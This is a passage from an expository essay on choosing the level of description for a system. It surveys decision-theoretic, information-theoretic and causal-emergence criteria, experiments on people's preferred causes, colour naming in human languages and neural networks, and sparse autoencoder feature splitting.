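The insurer should sell to anyone who smokes ten a day or fewer, and the doctor should offer the course to every smoker. Each needs a partition with only two blocks, but neither partition is finer than the other. The value of each record, per person, is:

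| Record | Value to the insurer | Value to the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| All four groups | £1,300 | £360 |
| More than ten a day, or not | £1,300 | £80 |
| Smoker, or not | £1,100 | £360 |

If the insurer and the doctor each chose the record with the higher mutual information with cancer, only the insurer would choose correctly. The insurer's record gives 0.024 bits about cancer and the doctor's gives 0.023, so the doctor would pick the insurer's and lose £280 per patient.

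Kinney's rule works like a minimal sufficient statistic, except that it merges two states if the same action is best in both, even if they give different predictions. This makes it much less sensitive to tiny differences. An applicant with a 4.9% risk and one with a 5.1% risk fall on opposite sides of the insurer's line, but misclassifying either costs only £100. In the three-bit example, someone paid only for guessing the next value of b3 should keep only b3, although it is the least informative bit.

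Pragmatists can also treat the information measures as a special case. Kinney and Lombrozo show that if a person's only aim is to report accurate probabilities, and the payoff is a logarithmic score, the value lost by coarsening equals the information lost. On this reading, anyone who uses mutual information has already chosen a purpose, and setting β decides how much complexity to accept in exchange for more information.

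*The problem of granularity for scientific explanation* (Kinney, 2019) argues that there is rarely only one level at which we can causally explain something. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (Kinney and Watson, 2020) builds the approach into an algorithm. It starts from causal feature learning, an existing method for finding high-level causes in low-level data, and argues that this method sometimes merges states that a user needs to keep separate and sometimes separates states that a user could merge.

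### When processing detail has a cost

The value of information gives no reason to discard useless detail, because a person can always ignore it. The four-group record is worth as much to the insurer as the two-block one. The coarser record is preferable only once we count the cost of collecting, storing or using detail. If asking about the number of cigarettes added more than £200 to the average cost of an application, the insurer would do better to ask only whether the applicant smokes.

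Genewein and Braun (2013), in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, put this cost into the choice of action. An agent observes a situation y, chooses an action x, and maximises

average payoff − (1/β) I(x;y).

The second term charges the agent for making its actions depend on the situation. The best policy has the same form as the bottleneck's solution, with payoff in place of similarity of predictions:

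p(x|y) = p(x) exp(β U(x,y)) / Z(y),

where U(x,y) is the payoff and Z(y) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Here β measures how cheaply the agent can process information. When β is very large, the agent does whatever is best in each situation. As β approaches zero, it acts in the same way in every situation.

In one of their examples, the agent faces two equally common tasks. One action earns 1 in the first task and nothing in the second, another does the reverse, and a third, the compromise, earns 0.7 in both. At β = 100 the agent always picks the action specialised for the task. At β = 1 it always picks the compromise, so it no longer distinguishes the tasks.

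The switch is abrupt. Always matching the action to the task takes 1 bit, or 0.69 in the natural units of the formula, and gains an extra 0.3, so it is worthwhile only if β is above about 2.3. But the agent can process less information by occasionally choosing the wrong specialised action, and solving the equations shows that this beats the compromise once β is above about 1.8. At that point the agent goes straight from using no information to using 0.41 bits, and it chooses correctly about 86% of the time.

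Another example shows that an agent may merge situations even when processing is only lightly penalised. The actions are patterns of black and white cells on a three-by-three grid. The first task rewards black cells, provided that one row and one column are completely white, so nine patterns are best. The second rewards any of the 126 patterns with exactly four black cells, which include those nine. At β = 10 the agent uses the same nine patterns for both tasks, because separate responses would need more processing without increasing the reward.

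Genewein and Braun conclude that abstraction results from limited capacity, whereas people often think of it as an extra step that takes a lot of computation. The exchange rate then need not depend on the modeller's taste, since we could in principle measure the resources an agent uses to process information. But the level still depends on the payoffs, so two agents with equal capacity but different tasks would merge different situations.

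### How people choose between coarse and detailed causes

Kinney and Lombrozo ran six experiments with about 2,400 US adults, recruited online, to test whether people trade detail against usefulness in this way. In the first, 450 participants read about an invented system, such as an insect called the Bricofly whose larvae sometimes develop blue wings. Blue wings developed in 1% of larvae raised in cold tanks and 70% of those raised in warm, dry tanks. In warm, humid tanks the figure was 70%, 85% or 98%, depending on the version.

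Participants rated how good it would be to include various claims in a summary of these results. The coarse claim said that a warm tank causes blue wings, and the detailed claim said that a warm, humid tank does. In a second experiment, with 483 participants, people rated the coarse claim before they saw the detailed ones, in case seeing them together had made the coarse claim look redundant. The table shows how many participants rated the coarse claim strictly higher:

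| Experiment | Information lost by the coarse claim, in bits | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 36% |
| First | 0.01 | 21% |
| First | 0.06 | 10% |
| Second | 0 | 39% |
| Second | 0.04 | 10% |
| Second | 0.11 | 2% |

When humidity made no difference, participants rated the coarse claim higher on average, although most of them did not strictly prefer it. When humidity mattered a lot, they rated the detailed claim higher. A third experiment, with 458 participants, ruled out a rival explanation, that people choose the cause with the largest contrast between the effect's probability with and without it. Kinney and Lombrozo used data on which the two explanations made different predictions, and the ratings matched the predictions based on information loss.

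The fourth experiment, with 372 participants, tested the role of purpose directly. Participants chose headache medicines for a pharmacy manager. Type-1 Reptol helped 85% or 98% of patients, Type-2 Reptol helped 70%, and another ingredient helped 1%. When the manager wanted every medicine that helped at least half of patients, the type of Reptol made no difference to the decision. Participants then rated "Reptol" and "Type-1 Reptol" similarly as causes of relief, however much information "Reptol" lost. When the manager wanted only medicines that helped at least 80%, they preferred "Type-1 Reptol".

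This is good evidence that a decision changes how much detail people want, because the data on the medicines were the same in both conditions. It supports Kinney's full rule less well, since participants didn't mark down worthless detail. The main analysis excluded 408 people who failed the comprehension checks, more than it kept, but Kinney and Lombrozo found similar patterns when they included everyone.

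In the fifth experiment, 400 participants described in their own words what they had learned about similar choices. More of them said that the subtype didn't matter when it was irrelevant to the decision, and more distinguished the subtypes when it was relevant.

In the sixth experiment, 202 participants played a game in which they could buy a note card about the strengths of different remedies. One card showed only that mushrooms are stronger than flowers, and the other ranked all five remedies. When the cards cost the same, a large majority bought the ranking. When the ranking cost 20% more, many switched to the coarse card, especially if the mushrooms were almost equally strong. A further version reproduced the effect of price but found no significant effect of the value of the lost information.

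All these participants spent a few minutes on simple systems and mostly chose between levels that the researchers had supplied. A realist about levels could also accept the results, because people may find a coarse description convenient even if a different one is privileged.

### The same choice in causal modelling

Researchers who build causal models from raw data also have to choose a level. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, divide the choice into two parts. The modeller first groups the variables and then groups the values that each cluster of variables can take. In their example, a study of diet records the restaurant, the dish, the grams of carbohydrate, fat and protein in it, and the customer's body mass index. A food scientist drops the restaurant, puts the three nutrients in one cluster and treats two meals as the same if they have equal calories, where

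calories = 4 × carbohydrate + 9 × fat + 4 × protein.

Their formal condition on the clusters is that if any variable in a cluster affects a variable outside it, that outside variable must not affect anything in the cluster, because the coarse model would then contain a causal loop. This rules out some clusterings but allows many. Xia and Bareinboim note that earlier definitions could only be used to check whether one given model was an abstraction of another. Their method learns the coarse model from limited data. The first version uses clusters supplied by the modeller, and a later variant uses learned representations.

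Grouping values can also make a variable's effect ambiguous. Ten grams of fat and 22.5 grams of carbohydrate both contain 90 calories. If they affect body mass differently, adding 90 calories to somebody's diet has no single effect. We saw the same ambiguity with total cholesterol, and *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* points out that it would remain even without confounding or random error. Many researchers therefore restrict which variables may count as causes.

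A restriction of this kind can rule out a level as too coarse for a given effect but not as too fine, and the modeller still has to choose the effect. Calories might be adequate for a study of weight, but a study of blood sugar would need to separate carbohydrate from fat.

### Red, scarlet and the pigeon

Philosophers such as Hilary Putnam, Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens have argued that high-level explanations are sometimes better as explanations, not just more convenient. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) examines one attempt to justify this. James Woodward's interventionist account holds that X causes Y if, in some circumstances, an intervention on X would change Y. He adds that a good cause is proportional to its effect, with just enough detail to bring the effect about.

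The standard example is a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. It sees a scarlet target and pecks. Proportionality seems to favour "red" over "scarlet" as the cause, since any other shade of red would have had the same effect.

Franklin-Hall replies that this depends on the alternative we have in mind. One variable could take the values "scarlet" and "cyan", and another "red" and "not red". Changing the value of either variable changes whether the pigeon pecks. Each therefore matches the effect one to one, so proportionality gives no reason to prefer either.

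Requiring the cause to cover all the ways the effect might come about leads to explanations that scientists don't give. The requirement does favour "red" over "scarlet or cyan", because "scarlet or cyan" omits crimson, green and many other colours. But the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had offered it food, tickled its chin or stimulated its brain, so the requirement also favours "a red target, or food, or tickling, or stimulation" over "red".

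Interventionists might then weigh coverage against stability. A causal relationship is more stable the fewer background conditions it needs. "Red" is more stable than the long list because it needs only light and a pigeon with an intact visual system, whereas each item on the list adds its own conditions. But Franklin-Hall shows that we can write each item's conditions into the variable. The resulting variable takes one value in all the complete circumstances in which the pigeon would peck and another in all those in which it wouldn't. This variable explains almost nothing, even though it meets all three requirements perfectly.

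This last variable is a relabelling of the effect. The bottleneck likewise returned Y itself when X determined Y. Kinney's rule can also favour a relabelling, since someone betting on whether the pigeon will peck would pay more to know this variable than to know the colour of the target. Kinney avoids the problem in his example by starting from an ordinary variable, the number of cigarettes, and asking only how finely to divide it.

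Kinney (2019) raises a separate objection to proportionality in *On the explanatory depth and pragmatic value of coarse-grained, probabilistic, causal explanations*. He argues that when causes only change the probability of an effect, a more proportional cause isn't always more abstract. In the smoking example, each of the four groups has a different risk, so the most detailed cause gives the most information about cancer.

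Woodward has since changed his definition. As Kinney and Lombrozo explain, a variable with the values "scarlet", "another red" and "not red" is now just as proportional as one with the values "red" and "not red", because both determine whether the pigeon pecks. We may then choose the coarser variable because it loses no information about whether the pigeon pecks. This settles the choice between those two, but it doesn't exclude the variable that relabels the effect.

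### Natural properties or shared needs

Franklin-Hall concludes that interventionists need a further limit on which variables count, and considers two kinds. One is metaphysical and requires causes to be natural properties, which the philosopher David Lewis distinguished from arbitrary combinations. This would presumably exclude the long list. But if we identify natural properties by looking at the ones scientists use, we only repeat the scientists' choices without explaining them.

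The other is pragmatic. John Campbell prefers variables that we can manipulate ourselves. For example, we can change what somebody does far more easily by talking to them than by adjusting their neurons, which favours psychological explanations of behaviour. Franklin-Hall objects that the right level would then change with our technology, and that astrophysicists explain stars that nobody can manipulate.

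Woodward, in his work on variable choice, takes a position between these two. He assumes that some variables are better than others for causal analysis, and defends several criteria for choosing them within the interventionist framework. The Brains Blog's *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* agrees with him that we should judge theories of causal reasoning by how well they serve our goals as agents. *A model based approach to the problem of variable choice* instead justifies choices by the measurements, data and modelling techniques available to scientists. This approach fits much scientific practice, but like Campbell's proposal, it makes the level depend on equipment.

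Kinney gives up the search for a level independent of anyone's interests. In his view, nature determines which theories are true, but we can state the truth in more or less detail, and what we care about will always guide that choice. He accepts that some research has no practical aim, and claims only to explain why we sometimes prefer less detail. His account still implies that if an insurer stops selling to smokers, the best explanation of Jones's cancer changes for that insurer, although nothing about Jones has changed.

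Pragmatists also have to explain why people with different purposes agree so often. The natural reply is that people have similar senses and memories and share many needs, such as finding food and avoiding burns, so it isn't surprising that they end up with similar concepts. People also don't know what they will need next. Kinney and Lombrozo suggest this as a reason people may keep some information that has no value for their current decision.

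But shared needs don't always lead to a coarse level. If the doctor and the insurer share one record, it needs three blocks: non-smokers, people who smoke up to ten a day, and people who smoke more. This is the least element above their two partitions in the lattice. Each additional user with a different threshold would split it further, and with enough such users the record would have to give the exact number of cigarettes.

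A shared record stays coarse only if different users draw their lines in the same place. Suppose the risk were 1% for everyone who smoked up to ten a day and 15% for everyone who smoked more. Insurers charging different premiums between £1,000 and £15,000 for the same policy would then all draw the line at ten. The jump in risk explains why such different premiums lead to the same partition, even if the pragmatist can say that all these insurers have similar needs.

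## Whether the proposals pick the same level of one system

Insurers with very different premiums can still divide customers at the same point if risk jumps there. Criteria for choosing a level could agree in a similar way. If criteria based on prediction, causation, sample size and long-term behaviour all picked the same partition, it would be hard to deny that the level belongs to the system. But if they pick different partitions, whoever chooses the criterion in effect chooses the level.

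### The three-bit example and an easier case

The middle column of the table shows the result of applying each criterion to the three-bit example. The right-hand column shows the results for a variant in which b1 still flips with probability 0.01, but b2 and b3 are fresh coin tosses at every step.

| Criterion | Three-bit example | One persistent bit, two random |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient statistic | "all three" | "b1" |
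| Bottleneck with hard partitions | "b1", "b1 and b2" or "all three", depending on β | "b1" for any β above 1.09 |
| Natural latent, equal weights | Tie between "b1" and "b1 and b2" | "b1" |
| Informational closure | 16 levels | Many levels, including pure noise |
| Lattice of causal states | 16 levels | "b1" and a constant |
| Effective information | "all three" | Tie between "b1" and finer levels |
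| Normalised causal score | "b1" | "b1" |
| Bottleneck, 20 steps ahead | "b1" for β from 2.2 to 20,700 | "b1" for any β above 2.2 |
| Best predictions from a sample | "b1", then "b1 and b2" from about 20 pairs, "all three" from about 170 | "b1" |
| Largest kink angle | "b1 and b2" | "b1" |
| Payoff from guessing the next reading | Depends on the payoff | "b1" or nothing |

In the three-bit example, each of the three main candidates wins under some criterion. Counting the criteria that favour each one wouldn't help, because several criteria are variations on mutual information and we could add more of them.

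Most of this disagreement comes from the example's deliberately graded noise. The second bit carries half a bit of information about its next value, so small changes in the weights or the sample size can change whether a proposal keeps it. In the variant, each bit is either almost perfectly reliable or worthless, so the choice of weights hardly matters. For example, a natural latent keeps b1 unless we weight redundancy errors more than eleven times as heavily as mediation errors.

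Some disagreements have other causes. Closure lists levels without ranking them, so it can't give a single answer in either column. Effective information has no penalty for extra states, so it can't distinguish "b1" from "all three" when the other two bits are useless. And someone who needs to know the current value of b2 will still record it, whatever it does next.

Some of the agreement in the right-hand column is also fragile. If b2 and b3 flipped with probability 0.4999, the minimal sufficient statistic and effective information would again pick "all three", and the lattice of causal states would again have at least 16 levels. The other rows would barely change.

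### Two persistent bits

The criteria can disagree even when a system separates cleanly into lasting features and noise. Suppose b1 flips with probability 0.001, b2 flips with probability 0.002, and b3 is a coin toss. Most people would say that this system retains two bits. As a natural latent, "b1 and b2" has a total error of 0.03 bits, while "b1" alone has an error of 0.99 bits.

The normalised causal score is nevertheless higher for "b1" (0.989) than for the pair (0.984). For independent bits like these, the score is the average information per bit stored, so leaving out the less reliable bit always raises it, however much information that bit carries. If the two bits were equally reliable, "b1" and the pair would tie. Hoel's rule of taking the level that merges the fewest states would then select the pair, but the rule applies only to exact ties.

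Jansma and Hoel rank each level by how much it improves on every finer level, which gives a more sensible result. The pair contributes about 0.17 and "b1" at most 0.005. The two rankings are based on the same score but put different levels first.

### Comparisons of causal measures

In the broadest published comparison, *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2022) examined more than a dozen measures of causal strength from philosophy, statistics, psychology and genetics. They argue that nearly all of them combine sufficiency (the probability of the effect given the cause) and necessity (the probability that the effect fails to occur without the cause).

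Their test system has 16 states in two groups of eight, and it jumps back and forth between the groups. They varied how predictable each jump was and how often different states led to the same state. Then they merged each group into one state. The resulting two-state system alternates, so it is perfectly predictable however noisy the 16-state system is.

Every measure gave the coarse system a higher score under some conditions, mostly when the detailed system was noisy. The only exception was effective information when averaged over the whole system with states weighted by how often they occur, because this average is mutual information, which can't rise when we merge states. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) takes the results to mean that causal emergence is widespread whichever measure we use.

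The results rebut the objection that causal emergence is peculiar to effective information. They are weaker evidence that the measures would choose the same level, because Comolatti and Hoel compared the finest level with only one coarse level, which they had picked beforehand, although sixteen states can be partitioned in more than ten billion ways. The coarse level was also noise-free by design, so any measure that penalises noise was likely to score it higher.

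The measures are also less independent than their origins suggest. Comolatti and Hoel point out that, under certain assumptions, three measures by the computer scientist Judea Pearl coincide with earlier ones by the philosophers Ellery Eells and David Lewis and the psychologist Patricia Cheng.

We can see what happens when the level isn't fixed by applying some of the measures to the three-bit process. Eells subtracts the probability of the effect under all the other causes from its probability under the actual cause. The philosopher Patrick Suppes makes the same subtraction but includes the actual cause among the alternatives. Averaged over all transitions, the results are:

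| Level | Eells | Suppes | Effective information, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "b1" | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| "b1 and b2" | 0.72 | 0.54 | 1.42 |
| "all three" | 0.38 | 0.33 | 1.54 |

A different level comes first under each measure. At a level with n equally likely states, Suppes's figure is (1 − 1/n) times Eells's, so within that level both measures rank causes in the same order of strength. But the factor is 1/2 for two states, 3/4 for four and 7/8 for eight, and this variation is enough to reverse the order of "b1" and "b1 and b2". The choice of measure therefore determines which level is picked, even though it makes almost no difference to ordinary causal questions.

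The original and revised versions of Hoel's own theory disagree in a similar way about his system of eight states in two groups of four. He shifted the system's probabilities over 50 steps until every state always led to itself. The normalised score was higher for the two groups than for the states, but the gap shrank and disappeared at the end. Effective information was never higher for the groups. For example, when each state leads to itself with probability 0.625, effective information is 1.45 bits for the states and 1 bit for the groups, while the normalised scores are 0.48 and 1.

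Hoel's complaint that effective information misses the groups is reasonable at the start, when the members of a group are interchangeable. It is less convincing near the end, when merging the members loses two bits that the system preserves almost perfectly.

### Comparisons of closure

Pfante, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) studied how four precise definitions of closure relate to each other in discrete systems whose levels are coarse-grainings of one another.

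Even two simple versions can give different answers. One requires a level to be Markov, meaning that once we know its present value, its past doesn't help us predict its future. The other requires informational closure, meaning that once we know the level's present value, the present state of the full system doesn't help us predict the level's future either. Suppose coin C is tossed at every step, and coin A copies C one step later. The record of A looks like a series of independent tosses, so A is Markov. But A isn't informationally closed, because we can predict its next value exactly from the current value of C.

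In *Object oriented models vs. data analysis* (2015), Jürgen Jost, who took part in that comparison, gives some reason to think that nature favours certain levels. He points out that simple and accurate models often work at one scale and fail at the scales on either side. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations describe precisely how a single neuron fires. One level down are ion channels that open and close at random, and one level up are networks of neurons that need quite different models. Jost asks why such levels exist and why they seem so rare. But scientists found these levels by looking for equations that worked, so we can't infer from them whether any of the formal criteria would have picked them out.

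### Putting the criterion into the definition

Kaiwei Liu and Jiang Zhang acknowledge in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* that existing criteria can rank the same system differently. They respond by defining emergence relative to an attribute that the researcher chooses, so asking for a level requires naming a criterion. A coarse-graining counts as emergent if the field's rules allow it, it does more than rename things, and the coarse description does better than the fine one on the chosen attribute.

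The second condition excludes relabellings and any other change that counts as purely descriptive under the researcher's theory. The third allows many different attributes. Liu and Zhang discuss one of them, predictive efficiency, which is the information a description gives about the future divided by the memory it uses. In the three-bit process, it gives the same figures as the normalised causal score. The two lines of research agree here, although both measures amount to dividing the same information by the same number of bits.

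Another attribute is approximate dynamical reversibility, which measures how close a system is to one that we could run backwards. Researchers calculate it from the singular values of the transition table, which measure how well different patterns survive a step, and they discard values below a threshold. For the three-bit process, the values are 1, 0.98, 0.78, 0.76, 0.40, 0.39, 0.31 and 0.31. The choice of threshold also determines the level, since 0.9 leaves only the values that "b1" needs and 0.5 leaves those that "b1 and b2" needs.

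Liu and Zhang illustrate their definition with two pairs of systems that don't change over time. The first pair are irregular polygons with 81 corners, which they reduce to nine by averaging each run of nine corners. They measure how far each shape is from perfect rotational symmetry and from perfect dihedral symmetry, which also involves reflections. The second pair are networks of 450 nodes in nine communities, which they reduce to one node per community.

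| System | Attribute | Fine | Coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| More even polygon | Distance from rotational symmetry | 1.652 | 0.826 |
| | Distance from dihedral symmetry | 0.546 | 0.076 |
| Less even polygon | Distance from rotational symmetry | 7.163 | 7.843 |
| | Distance from dihedral symmetry | 0.531 | 0.042 |
| Weakly linked communities | Global efficiency | 0.291 | 0.875 |
| | Edge density | 0.022 | 0.750 |
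| | Clustering | 0.166 | 0.600 |
| Ring of communities | Global efficiency | 0.568 | 0.521 |
| | Edge density | 0.321 | 0.250 |
| | Clustering | 0.766 | 0 |

Smaller distances are better for the polygons, and larger numbers are better for the networks. Liu and Zhang require every attribute to improve, so the more even polygon and the weakly linked network show emergence and the other two systems don't. The less even polygon fails only because its rotational symmetry gets worse. Someone who cared only about dihedral symmetry would say the same coarse-graining does show emergence.

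The ring fails on all three counts. Its clustering falls to zero because clustering counts triangles, and a ring of nine nodes has none, whatever the communities look like inside. Liu and Zhang also caution that merging a community changes what path length and density mean, so a higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that information travels better. Both pairs apply one kind of coarse-graining to different systems, so they show that the result depends on the system. As Liu and Zhang say, they don't show how different observers would judge the same system.

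After choosing an attribute, we could look for the coarse-graining that scores highest on it. Liu and Zhang hold that this optimum needn't be unique or emergent. The three-bit example supports both points, since two levels tie on natural-latent errors and no coarse level has as much effective information as the exact state.

The definition helps two researchers see whether they disagree about the attribute, the permitted coarse-grainings or the arithmetic, but it doesn't help them choose an attribute. Liu and Zhang recognise the risk that a claim of emergence could mean only that somebody's preferred description scores well on their own preferred measure. They want researchers to justify the attribute before looking for a coarse-graining that scores well on it.

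### A test with planted levels

A blind test would guard against that danger. Somebody would build systems with known levels, scramble the names of the states, and give each system to people who apply the different criteria. Every team would fix its exchange rate, horizon, error weights and thresholds in advance and then return a partition. The organisers could score an answer T against the planted level T′ by

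H(T|T′) + H(T′|T),

which ignores relabelling and gives credit for near misses. For example, answering "b1" when the planted level was "b1 and b2" would cost one bit.

Some of the systems should have one level, some several nested levels, and some two levels, neither finer than the other. Others should have no level between the exact state and the trivial one, so that a method that always finds a level doesn't look better than it is. Systems with two persistent bits of slightly different reliability would be especially useful, because the criteria give different answers for them even though their structure is clear.

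None of the published comparisons goes this far. Comolatti and Hoel supplied the coarse level themselves, and Liu and Zhang supplied their own groupings. Jansma and Hoel can build systems in which only one level contributes, but they use their own score to confirm which level that is.

The main difficulty is that nobody can plant a level without some idea of what a level is. Starting from a closed level favours closure, and starting from an error-correcting code favours causal emergence. The test would therefore need several builders with different recipes, and perhaps some real artefacts, such as small processors whose designers know which groups of transistors form a logic gate. If each criterion recovered levels planted by other recipes about as well as those planted by the recipe that favours it, that would be strong evidence that the criteria detect the same feature of the system. If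 each recovered only the kind of level its own definition describes, the criteria would be detecting different properties that are all called "levels".

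## Whether different learners settle on the same resolution

Comparing learners gives evidence about resolution without anyone having to build in a known one. If the world sets the resolution, people and machines that learn about it separately should settle on the same one despite differences in memory, experience and aims, whereas a resolution that depends on the learner should vary with those differences.

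Agreement between learners can mislead because they may have copied each other or share the same limits. Disagreement can also mislead, because the system may have several real levels and each learner may have found a different one. The most informative results are agreement between learners with little in common and disagreement between learners that differ in only one respect.

### Colour names in 111 languages

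Colour is a demanding case, because Tan and colleagues found few prominent corners when they grouped colours by the objects that have them. The World Color Survey recorded how speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies name 330 colour chips. *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) added English and compared all 111 languages with the best naming systems under the information bottleneck. In its model, X is the speaker's slightly blurred idea of a colour, T is the word, and Y is the colour the listener has to work out.

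For each language, they found the exchange rate β at which its naming system came closest to optimal. The average β was 1.03, with a standard deviation of 0.01. At that β, a language typically fell 0.18 bits short of the best possible score. (These averages leave out 15 languages with too few responses.) Every language was close to the curve, but they were at different points along it:

| Language | Main colour terms | Fitted β | Shortfall, in bits |
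|---|---|---|---|
| Yacouba (Ivory Coast) | 3 | 1.017 | 0.16 |
| Agarabi (Papua New Guinea) | 6 | 1.033 | 0.22 |
| Dyimini (Ivory Coast) | 6 | 1.038 | 0.13 |
| English | 11 | 1.085 | 0.42 |

Of all the languages, Yacouba has the lowest β and English has the highest. Agarabi and Dyimini have the same number of main terms, but Dyimini speakers agree more about what to call blue, so their system stores more information.

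The fitted β hardly changes between Yacouba, which has three colour terms, and English, which has eleven. The slope of the curve is 1/β, so the curve turns by less than two degrees between the two languages. Along this nearly straight stretch, each extra bit that a language stores gives its listeners almost one more bit about the colour, and the curve has no corner that would favour three terms over eleven. Languages can therefore have nearly the same β and still divide up colours at very different resolutions.

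To test whether any sensible naming system would be near the curve, Zaslavsky and colleagues shifted each language's categories around the range of hues, and 93% of the languages did better than all 39 of their shifted versions. They also built 1,800 artificial systems out of random compact categories in colour space, which fell 0.33 bits short on average. Real languages do better than these systems, but not by very much.

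The fitted β also depends on how often people need to talk about each colour, which nobody has measured for most of these languages. Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated these frequencies from the naming data. When they assumed that all colours come up equally often, the average β rose to 1.06. Their model also predicts that yellow is among the first categories to appear, but the languages with the fewest terms have words for black, white and red.

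### Replications and criticisms

*Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* rebuilt the model and got the same result, but noted that languages cluster at the simple end of the curve and leave much of the rest empty. Researchers have tried to explain this by industrialisation and by what people need to communicate. If either explanation is right, the range of levels reflects how people live as well as what colours are like.

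Other studies have extended the approach to container names, animal names, pronouns, and grammatical markers such as tense. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) found that efficient systems of animal names, arranged from simple to complex, capture parts of a known hierarchy in how languages name animals. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) questions such extensions. For colours, we can measure how well people tell neighbouring shades apart and build this imprecision into the model, but it isn't clear what the equivalent would be for relatives such as aunts and cousins.

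Efficiency also doesn't capture something human systems share. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) describes many highly efficient systems that look unlike any human one. Its simulated neural networks developed human-like systems most clearly when each generation both learned from the last and had to communicate. Another possible explanation for what human systems share is convexity, which means that a category includes everything between its members. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems*, show that neither convexity nor efficiency entails the other. Convexity couldn't determine the resolution anyway, since we can divide a convex category into smaller convex ones.

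Learners can also reach agreement through contact. Taliaferro, Imel and colleagues, in *Bilinguals exhibit semantic convergence while maintaining near-optimal efficiency*, found that the category systems of a bilingual's two languages move closer together. Both remain near-optimal, so they could have stayed apart under the bottleneck. A level shared by neighbouring languages might therefore reflect their speakers' history more than the world.

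### Basic-level categories

The evidence for a privileged level is much stronger for everyday objects than for colours. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (1976), Eleanor Rosch, Carolyn Mervis and colleagues asked people to list the attributes of categories at three levels, such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair. People listed few attributes shared by all furniture, many shared by all chairs, and only a few more for kitchen chairs. When people named pictures, they nearly always used the middle-level name, although they knew the others.

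This pattern resembles a corner in a trade-off curve. Going from furniture to chair adds a lot of information, but going further to kitchen chair adds little. Rosch and colleagues explained it partly by the structure of the world, where certain attributes tend to occur together. Creatures with feathers usually have wings and beaks too, so a category that picks out one of these attributes usually captures the others as well.

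But the middle level wasn't always where they expected it. They had predicted that categories such as maple and trout would be basic, based on anthropologists' work on how people in small farming societies name plants and animals. For their American participants, the basic categories were tree and fish. The maples were presumably much the same in both places, but city dwellers know less about them.

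James Tanaka and Marjorie Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, tested the effect of knowledge by comparing dog experts and bird experts. In their own field, the experts listed about as many new attributes for specific kinds, such as robin or beagle, as for bird or dog, and recognised the specific kinds just as quickly. They still had the middle level, bird or dog, but it had lost its advantage. In the other group's field they behaved like non-experts, so the difference didn't come from a general liking for detail.

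This result fits several views. A realist can say that breeds and species are real levels that novices haven't noticed yet. Someone who thinks the data determine the level can say that experts have seen more dogs, and a pragmatist can say that dog breeders need to tell beagles from bassets. Expertise changes both what people know and what they need, so we can't tell which of these changed the level they use. Kinney and Lombrozo separated the two by changing the decision while holding the data fixed, and people's preferred level of detail changed with the decision.

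### Networks that name colours

We can vary artificial learners much more freely than people. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained pairs of networks to play a game in which one had to tell the other which colour it had seen. The networks invented their own signals without being taught any colour words, and the resulting systems were about as accurate and as complex as human ones.

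Chaabouni and colleagues also found that the efficiency and the narrow range of complexity depended on making the networks use discrete signals. They concluded that efficient colour categories are a general property of discrete communication and don't require human biology. Quite different learners therefore seem to have reached similar levels because of the channel between them rather than anything about colour, so their agreement supports a realist view less than it first appears to.

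Language models learn from human writing, which already contains human categories, so they aren't independent learners in this sense. They still don't settle on one resolution. In *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) asked 39 models from six families to name the 330 survey chips using English colour terms. Many used simpler systems than English speakers do, although larger models trained to follow instructions came closer to the English system. Two models' categories looked more like those of other languages in the survey.

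Imel and Zaslavsky also tested the models on invented words. They gave a model a few examples from a random naming system, had it name all the colours, and used some of its answers as the examples for the next generation. An earlier experiment had done this with people, in 20 chains of 13 generations, and the random systems came to resemble those of real languages. The models' systems also became more efficient over the generations, but only Gemini 2.0 covered the wide range of complexity found in people's systems. The other models drifted to simple systems with little detail. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may behave differently.

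*Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found a similar split among five vision-language models. Some mostly used basic terms such as "blue", while others regularly added "light" and "dark". Changing a model's language component affected its colour names even when its visual processing stayed the same. Beyond colour, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that language models recover the boundaries of human categories but discard finer distinctions that people keep.

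### Dictionaries of features

Naming tasks only show the distinctions that a network expresses. To find the ones it makes internally, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network trained on the first one's internal activity. At each word, this activity is a long list of numbers. The autoencoder rewrites the list as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary, then tries to reconstruct the original numbers. Training minimises

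reconstruction error + λ × penalty for active features,

where λ sets how strongly to favour using few features. The researcher chooses λ and the size of the dictionary. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes, that size is a setting of the method, and the number of features the network really has is unknown.

Trenton Bricken and colleagues, who popularised the method in 2023, hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain a network's true features. They also found a problem they called feature splitting. One dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A larger dictionary had three in its place, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text.

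Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether any dictionary size gives a privileged set of features. Such a set would have to be unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature divides further). They trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 features, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and also used two existing dictionaries for the newer Gemma 2 2B.

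Their test of completeness moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. A feature that improved the reconstruction supplied information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated features already there. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they sorted features by how closely their directions matched any in the smaller dictionary. In the step from 768 features to 1,536, they classed 657 as new, including one for the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete, and they also found new features at later steps.

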